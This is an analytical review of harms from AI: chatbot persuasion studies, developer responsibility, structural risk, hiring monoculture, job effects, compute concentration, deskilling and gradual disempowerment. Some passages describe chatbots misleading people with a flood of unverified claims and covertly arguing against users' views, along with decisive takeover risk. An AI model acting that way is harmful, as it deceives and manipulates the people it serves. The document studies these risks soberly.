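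*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, which went up to £1,000 for every group except the random members of the public. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to research them. The table shows how much each group shifted participants' ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

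| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost by about 4 points.

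The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also almost unable to tell which persuaders had made more things up. This makes Simon's distinction difficult to apply. A person who receives 37 claims in about a quarter of an hour can inspect them in principle, but is unlikely to check more than a few. An AI could therefore mislead people effectively without being misused, since whoever deployed it might not have intended to deceive anyone.

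In another experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. Hardly anyone would call this misuse, but a fraudster with a fake charity could presumably use the same persuasive ability.

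The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

These were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation, which most voters would avoid. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use, assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them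 then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 21 points are not comparable with the 13 in the table, which come from a 0 to 100 scale. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument.

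This is good evidence against the fear that chatbots can easily change people's politics without their noticing, but weaker evidence about campaigns that get people to talk openly. *AI chatbots can influence voters* (Vanguard, 2025) reports that in experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, roughly one in ten of the opposition supporters who talked to a chatbot changed how they said they would vote, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did.

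A rule requiring disclosure when a chatbot is meant to persuade might help more than a rule about misuse. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect by an estimated 2 points or more on all 60 policy issues tested. Labels that only identify a message as AI-generated have not reduced persuasion in this way, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. A disclosure rule would apply equally to honest and dishonest campaigns, so nobody would have to prove bad intentions.

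### Who takes the blame

Talk of misuse might suit developers because it directs attention to criminals and suggests that the product was fine until the wrong person used it. In the Grok case, users typed the requests, and a company in X's position could try to place all the responsibility on them.

In January 2026 the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the investigation would determine whether X had treated people's rights "as collateral damage of its service".

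People who study misuse also propose many measures for developers. Anderljung and Hazell discuss choosing safer training data, testing models for dangerous abilities before release, checking who customers are, filtering what the models produce, and making harmful material traceable to its source. They point out that the law can give a company a reason to prevent crimes committed by others. For example, an American law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges above $50, which encourages banks to invest in security.

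So the category doesn't have to excuse developers, but many of the duties it suggests are still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, and noted that most such efforts were voluntary. Developers also lose much of their control once people can download a model. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, could easily switch off its safety filter.

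Offering a model only through a company's own service makes misuse easier to prevent, but it also suits a company that sells access. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that academics without access to a model cannot examine it properly. A developer could then cite the threat of misuse by outsiders to avoid scrutiny of its own conduct.

A developer can also misuse its own model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive AI could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Identity checks and abuse monitoring would not catch this, since the company runs them. The eight-week experiment suggests that such covert persuasion would have only a small effect on each user, but hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some elections are very close.

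## Harm from systems that work as designed and are not misused

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that AI could do serious damage even when nobody intends harm and no system fails. They objected that the categories of accident and misuse both direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. The chain often starts much earlier, and it may be easier to break at another point.

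Their historical example is the railways of Europe before the First World War. On one well-known account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war even though many of the decisions were defensive. The trains worked as designed, and carrying troops is not a misuse of a railway. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

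### How AI and incentives affect each other

AI can change people's incentives. A country that could still retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to strike first in a crisis. If AI helped a rival track its missiles and submarines, the country might fear losing them and strike early, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The war that followed need not involve any AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this was. They also worried that if AI helps hackers more than defenders, governments will have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins.

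Incentives can also change how people build and use AI. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Later investigations showed that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, which may also have had faults. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have been under the same pressure.

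Laws on safety and liability can change such incentives for every company in a country at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the main obstacle is that regulators lack money and expertise. No authority exists to make rules between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents. He thought the United States might build them anyway if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

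### A test for structural harm

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give a definition that can serve as a test. They work at Google DeepMind, and Dafoe is one of them. A harm is structural if it arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and if none of these changes alone would have prevented it:

- changing one person's behaviour
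- changing one system's alignment, meaning how well its aims match its developer's
- changing one system's safety controls

Structural risk is one of four overlapping areas in their scheme. They leave it out of the rest of the paper because, they say, addressing it often requires new norms or institutions, so an AI developer can do less about it.

The Uber crash does not clearly pass this test, because the woman would probably have lived if the engineers had left the brake enabled. The structural explanation works better for the risk of such crashes than for this death. If one engineer had refused to disable the brake, another might have agreed, or the company might have compromised safety in some other way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. So whether a case passes the test can depend on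 whether someone asks about one event or about how often such events happen.

### Five employers and one hiring tool

Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and every employer screens applicants with software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. In one case, the employers use five different tools whose mistakes are unrelated. In the other, they all use the same tool, which wrongly rejects the same people every time.

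| Employers that wrongly reject the applicant | Applicants, with five unrelated tools | Applicants, with one shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| One | 32,805 | 0 |
| Two | 7,290 | 0 |
| Three | 810 | 0 |
| Four | 45 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 10,000 |

The chance that five unrelated tools all reject the same qualified person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. With a shared tool, it is 1 in 10. The total number of wrongful rejections is 50,000 in both cases, and an auditor who examined any one employer would report an error rate of 10%. But the shared tool concentrates the rejections on 10,000 people, who get no interviews.

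Making the shared tool more accurate would not remove the difference. If it wrongly rejected only 5% of qualified people, 5,000 people would still be rejected by every employer, compared with one person under the five less accurate tools.

The example only partly passes the DeepMind test. If one employer switched to a tool with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes, the number of people rejected by every employer would fall from 10,000 to 1,000. But that employer would have little reason to switch, because it would still wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants and its audit results would not improve.

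### Evidence from real job applications

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021, showing that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off because its failures are correlated.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for the effect in real decisions. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. The records covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company used 555 models for 1,746 positions, and 42 of them served more than one employer.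 It also stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days.

On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which usually meant that no human considered them. Of people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had rejected people independently at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is also more than independent rejections would produce.

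For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. However, the experimenters had tried to make the invented applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who judged them separately would often agree. Some of the extra rejections at pymetrics may therefore reflect real differences between people, and the study did not test whether the games predict who will do a job well.

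The researchers also had pymetrics score a sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models, but people do not apply for every job. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that each person might plausibly apply for, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

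The same records show how an audit's scope can hide discrimination. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a gap small enough to pass the usual American test. When the researchers examined positions separately, 10.6% failed the test for black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of black applicants' applications. Even checking each position would not show whether the same person was failing everywhere, because an auditor has to follow individuals from one employer to another to find that out.

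*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models tend to make the same mistakes, so two employers could reject the same people even if they buy from different suppliers.

### Does a shared tool leave more people without jobs?

The five-employer example ignores the number of vacancies. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up unemployed however many tools employers use. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that formalised the worry. When the first company hires the candidate its tool ranks top, the second can hire the runner-up, even if it uses the same ranking. A shared tool shuts out more people only if companies hire everyone above a fixed score, and in that case the version with separate tools has more jobs.

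They also argue that a shared tool is not always more likely to exclude a whole racial or social group. If every available tool is extremely biased against some group, a shared tool is more dangerous. If none is, a shared tool cannot exclude an entire group, but a mixture of tools still could by chance. A single tool may also make discrimination easier to find and correct.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that several tools contain more information than one and may give unusual candidates a chance to prove themselves. A single system that combined many tools might do as well or better, but they think it is unclear whether anyone could build one in practice.

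Their argument about the number of jobs convincingly answers the claim that monoculture causes unemployment, but it is less reassuring about who is unemployed. A shared tool could keep rejecting the same people each time they look for work, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that long unemployment uses up savings and damages health. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports an argument by Creel and Hellman that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair even when the system is accurate overall.

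### Jobs that companies do not create

The American labour market looked strong on most measures in late 2026. Unemployment was 4% in November, and weekly new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). The Thanksgiving holiday lowered that week's number somewhat, but employment also fell by 6,000 jobs over the month.

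Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, found for the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that employers announced 692,510 job cuts between January and November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German news report on the same figures, says employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of the cuts, or about 21%. In November alone, AI was the reason given for 28%.

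Those numbers count announced layoffs rather than actual ones, and they rely on the reasons employers give. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by economists at Stanford, notes that some companies that blame AI seem to be undoing excessive hiring from the pandemic or freeing up money to invest in AI. In the second case, people lose their jobs because of AI even though it doesn't do their work. The economists think AI's effect on total employment is probably small so far. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed.

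Young workers may be an exception. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large payroll company. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no similar gap.

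Employers seem to have created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing them. This makes the harm hard to see, because a graduate whom nobody hires cannot tell whether AI had anything to do with it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures do not prove that AI is the cause. The evidence for AI is that the gap is concentrated in occupations where people use it to automate tasks, and that the gap remains when the researchers exclude technology companies or account for interest rates and remote work. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before AI was widely used. SIEPR's economists add that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after American interest rates started rising in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released.

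Researchers disagree about how much AI has reduced employment among young workers. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites studies from the United States and Sweden that found a decline in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and others that found no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a slowing economy and a long-standing skills mismatch. AI has probably contributed since about 2024, by which time it had become much more capable, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

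If AI is reducing the hiring of junior staff, this is a good candidate for structural harm. A company that replaces junior staff with software that works well has made no error and misused nothing. If it kept hiring beginners while its rivals stopped, it would help a few people but have to pay for their training itself. If every company makes the same sensible saving, they might all be short of experienced staff later.

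### Who owns and who uses the computers

Power over AI depends partly on computing capacity. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data do not cover every chip.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computers they use. Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. So the leading developers control less of the supply than people might assume, but some depend on their competitors for it. Anthropic, for example, rents capacity from Google and SpaceX, both of which develop rival models.

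*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that this kind of dependence is most harmful when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate terms, change provider or get a review. That applies to governments and small companies as well as workers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, cites the economist Luigi Zingales in warning that a company with market power has the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market.

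A 71% share is evidence of a risk but is not itself a harm. Showing harm would require evidence that customers paid more, competitors failed or laws changed because of it. It is also hard to say how much of the concentration AI caused. The same paper cites Korinek and Vipra, who find that the market for large AI models tends towards concentration because computing, data and skilled staff all bring economies of scale. But most of the five owners were already very large. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains how a company with an existing cloud business can reserve scarce chips, spread its costs over many services and build its own model into software that people already use. AI has therefore probably strengthened an advantage these companies had before.

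This risk fits the DeepMind test fairly well. If one of the five stopped buying chips, the others would presumably buy those chips instead. A competition authority could do more than any one of them, because it can set rules for all five.

### Pressure to release early

A developer that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to a rival, while the public gets most of the benefit. That benefit is smaller if the rival releases a similar model untested. Each developer may therefore test less than it would like to, even if all of them would prefer that everyone tested more. Some researchers fear that the same kind of pressure could lead people to hand control of society to AI bit by bit, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

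The competition is close. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, and Google DeepMind about 1.58 million, though the estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind could have been ahead. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

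These figures show that developers are spending heavily to keep up with each other, but not that any model came out too soon. Showing that would require knowing when the company would have released the model without competitors, and what its staff knew about the dangers at the time. Outsiders rarely learn this unless something goes badly wrong, as it did at Uber.

Shah and colleagues warn of a possible "race to the bottom on safety" and call for broader agreement on standards. It is useful to hear this from people inside one of the competing companies. But a developer may also find it convenient to say that competition makes caution difficult, because this spreads responsibility for its own decisions. One company's restraint would at least prevent the harm its own model would have done.

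### Electricity and pollution

OpenAI's computers had an electrical capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI says is enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in the same two years, so it was getting more computation from each unit of electricity, but computation grew much faster than efficiency.

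OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to run its products, which have around a billion users. Running them takes roughly one watt per user, less than a small light bulb uses. A user who gave up ChatGPT to protect the climate would make almost no difference, although a billion users together need as much power as a large power station can supply. OpenAI could make a difference by shrinking, but some of its users would move to other companies' models.

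It is much easier to show that AI uses this electricity than that AI has reduced anyone's chances of a job. Linking that use to specific harm is harder, because the resulting emissions depend on how the electricity is generated, and nobody can trace a particular flood or heatwave to a particular data centre.

Thomas and Bartolo compare harm from algorithms in general to pollution for this reason. Each weekly release of waste from a refinery may do little damage by itself, and people who fall ill may never connect their illness with the waste. Thomas and Bartolo cite the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who notes that European environmental law provides ways to show harm to society, because many cases would fail if someone had to prove that individual rights were violated. Smuha sees the same need in AI, where systems are opaque and their effects build up over years.

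### Is "structural" too vague?

Almost any harm from AI has structural causes if people look far enough back. A lawyer who files invented cases may have been short of time, and a fraudster who clones a voice is responding to how cheap cloning has become. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay broadly sympathetic to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, accepts this and recommends treating structure as a perspective on any risk rather than as a separate list of risks. On this view, one can sensibly ask how much changing people's incentives would reduce a particular danger, but not what proportion of the danger from AI is structural.

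The essay still separates cases where incentives make AI itself more dangerous, as at Uber, from cases where AI increases a danger that need not involve AI directly, such as nuclear war. One of the writers later found even this too elaborate and, in a comment on the essay, suggested simply remembering that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three.

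The DeepMind test is stricter, since it does not count a harm as structural merely because incentives contributed to it. It would exclude most invented court citations, because one careful lawyer could have prevented each of them. But it relies on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and cases such as the hiring tool are borderline. The word "structural" is probably more useful as a reason to look for remedies that apply to many companies at once than as a label for counting harms.

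### Accidents, misuse and blame

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, criticizes the older division between accident and misuse more harshly than Zwetsloot and Dafoe did. Krueger, an AI researcher, was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Krueger objects that "accident" suggests nobody could have predicted the disaster, when developers should have known better and some almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests that someone wanted the disaster to happen, but Krueger argues that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world and that most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. Krueger therefore thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change.

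Several readers thought Krueger had misunderstood the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with industrial accidents, which often come from obvious risks that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, said people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives discourage care.

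Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some version of the distinction between accident and misuse. Many newcomers assume that a warning about AI killing everyone must be about someone who wants that to happen, so it helps to have a term for a disaster that the developers did not want. But Byrnes agreed that the two categories do not cover everything. If two countries each used advanced AI to try to win a war, and the fighting killed everyone, the systems might have done what their owners asked, and neither side would have to be especially wicked.

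Rob Bensinger defended the division as a natural one between harm the developers intended and harm they did not. Bensinger also opposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness", because researchers who do not feel reckless would decide the warning was not about them. Krueger replied to Byrnes that a known side effect is not an accident, and later explained that the main objection was to treating the two words as the only options.

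Part of this argument is about what "accident" means in ordinary English, and the participants never settled it. But Shah's worry about "structural" is serious. If competition explains why Uber's engineers disabled the brake, they and their managers could say that anyone in their position would have done the same. One reader of the *Clarifications* essay objected even to calling the crash partly an accident, since the engineers presumably knew the change would make the car less safe.

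The law has a finer scale for this, which the comments on that essay also describe. The scale runs from intending a harm, to knowing it will be a side effect, to recklessly accepting a chance of it, to negligently failing to notice that chance, to a true accident that nobody could have been expected to foresee. An engineer who knew that disabling the brake might kill someone was reckless, and one who ought to have known was negligent. Neither judgement depends on whether the chief executive's plans or Uber's competitors also made the crash more likely. A court could hold the engineers and the company responsible, and a regulator could still require every manufacturer to leave the brakes on.

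## Reliance on AI and the loss of human control over decisions

Few people would call a recruiter reckless for asking a chatbot to summarise résumés, though a court might say that of the Uber engineers. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), many recruiters said they found it hard to work without AI or no longer wanted to. One said of reviewing résumés by hand, "I'm not going to read that." Some junior recruiters feared they couldn't do parts of the job without it.

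This kind of loss doesn't fit under bias, error or misuse. The recruiter chose the tool, it did what the recruiter asked, and each summary may have been useful. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the same pattern among doctors. Each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but together these decisions erode the doctors' skill. The loss also doesn't happen on a specific date, and no one is obviously to blame, which may help explain why human-computer interaction came last in the news from all six countries.

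### Experiments on skill loss

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly assigned 1,222 Americans to solve problems with or without a chatbot. The chatbot, GPT-5, already had the solutions, so participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The table shows how participants did on those three.

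| Task | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without AI throughout | Effect size (d) | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The effect size is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

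The first experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated the result. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the chatbot could meet this threshold without knowing any arithmetic, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand without help, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

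How well people did later seemed to depend on how they had used the chatbot. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the chatbot. But participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect how much they cared. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked a simulated assistant for more help when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Their later skill depended more on how much thinking they had still done themselves than on how often they had asked.

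These losses were small, and Liu and colleagues measured them immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes. Participants earned the same whether they were right or wrong, so some may have skipped problems out of irritation at losing the chatbot. Nobody knows whether the effect fades by the next day or builds up over years.

A developer could make a chatbot that gives hints instead of answers. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which practising maths with GPT-4 harmed high school students' later work, though a version designed as a tutor did less harm. But people often use AI because they don't want to do the work, and many would presumably switch to a product that did it for them.

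### Two studies of colonoscopy

Evidence from real work is scarcer. The most discussed case concerns software that highlights possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, counting only the examinations the doctors did without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

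If the software caused that fall, some patients had growths that their doctor missed but would once have found. But this was not a randomised experiment, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several reasons for doubt. The patients examined before and after the software was introduced differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. Other measures, such as the number of adenomas per examination, did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled.

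A Norwegian study published in June 2026 found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjustment for differences between patients, their results in the last phase were no better or worse than in the first.

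This is useful evidence against rapid skill loss, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, close to the 6 that Budzyń and colleagues reported. The software also never helped these doctors find more polyps. They may have kept their skill because they hardly relied on the software.

### Better tools and less checking

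Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Psychologists call the general tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence "automation bias".

When a tool becomes more accurate, its users may check its answers less often, which can cancel out most of the benefit. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong. Its user checks 80% of them and catches every error among those, so about 100 errors get through. The tool then improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong. The user, who now rarely finds a mistake, checks only 10% of them, and about 90 errors still get through.

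| Situation | Wrong answers | Answers checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool, 80% checked | 500 | 8,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Better tool, 80% checked | 100 | 8,000 | 80 | 20 |
| Better tool, 10% checked | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 90 |
| Better tool on unfamiliar work, 10% checked | 500 | 1,000 | 50 | 450 |

The better tool makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the number that go uncaught falls only from 100 to 90, or 0.9% of the answers. The better tool may still be worth using, because the user also makes 7,000 fewer checks. However, the remaining errors may harm someone other than the user, as when a welfare official saves time but a claimant wrongly loses a benefit.

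The last row is more worrying. If the work changes and the tool's error rate returns to 5%, a user who still checks only 10% will miss 450 errors, more than four times as many as with the old tool. The example also assumes that people catch every error they look at, which is optimistic if they have lost practice. Some researchers suggest that organisations run "reliance drills", periodic tests of whether their staff trust the AI too much.

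### Companion chatbots

Some AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional conversation, have tens of millions of users. If a companion encourages a user's delusion, that is arguably an error, but a user can also come to prefer its company to other people's because the product works well.

Studies often find that heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier than light users, but lonely people may use the chatbots more in the first place. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's loneliness, social health or relationships.

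Participants who most wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships. The measure counted both help and harm, so larger effects don't necessarily mean the chatbot hurt them. Ten minutes a day is also very different from talking to a companion all evening, and assigning people to do that in an experiment might be unethical.

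Serious dependence seems to affect only a small share of users. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding, based on the company's own detection method, that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people, though some of them may benefit from the attachment. Chatbots built for mental health support have produced small to moderate improvements in managing depression, and Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness.

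### The gradual disempowerment argument

Some researchers fear that whole societies could come to rely on AI in the same way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
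2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and cooperation.
3. If AI can do the work instead, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one spreads to the rest.
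6. In the end, people might be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Companies currently make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone will pay for their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people need.

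Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about governments, which need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but automated weapons and surveillance could remove that worry. Kulveit and colleagues cite oil states as a partial precedent, since governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway is an exception because it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, though it still needs its citizens' work.

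The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, so those that destroyed their followers tended to die out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an ideology AI systems could create and spread among themselves would not face this limit.

People could try to use one social system to protect themselves from another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them.

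This could happen "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". No system has to malfunction or acquire aims of its own, and nobody has to misuse one. People might even become richer. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have less and less say. Whether this harms people depends on how much their interests include having a say.

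### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides existential risks from AI into decisive and accumulative ones. Decisive risks come from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up, much as climate change does, through many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until another shock causes irreversible collapse.

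Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative type with a scenario set in 2040. In it, fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networks of household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any of these alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

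Much of the scenario consists of ordinary misuse. A fraud investigator or a privacy regulator could recognise most of the individual events, but neither would be responsible for noticing society's growing fragility. The three categories can therefore cover many of the events but not their combined danger. Kasirzadeh thinks the scenario could help reconcile people who worry about present harms with people who worry about extinction, since those harms could lead to extinction.

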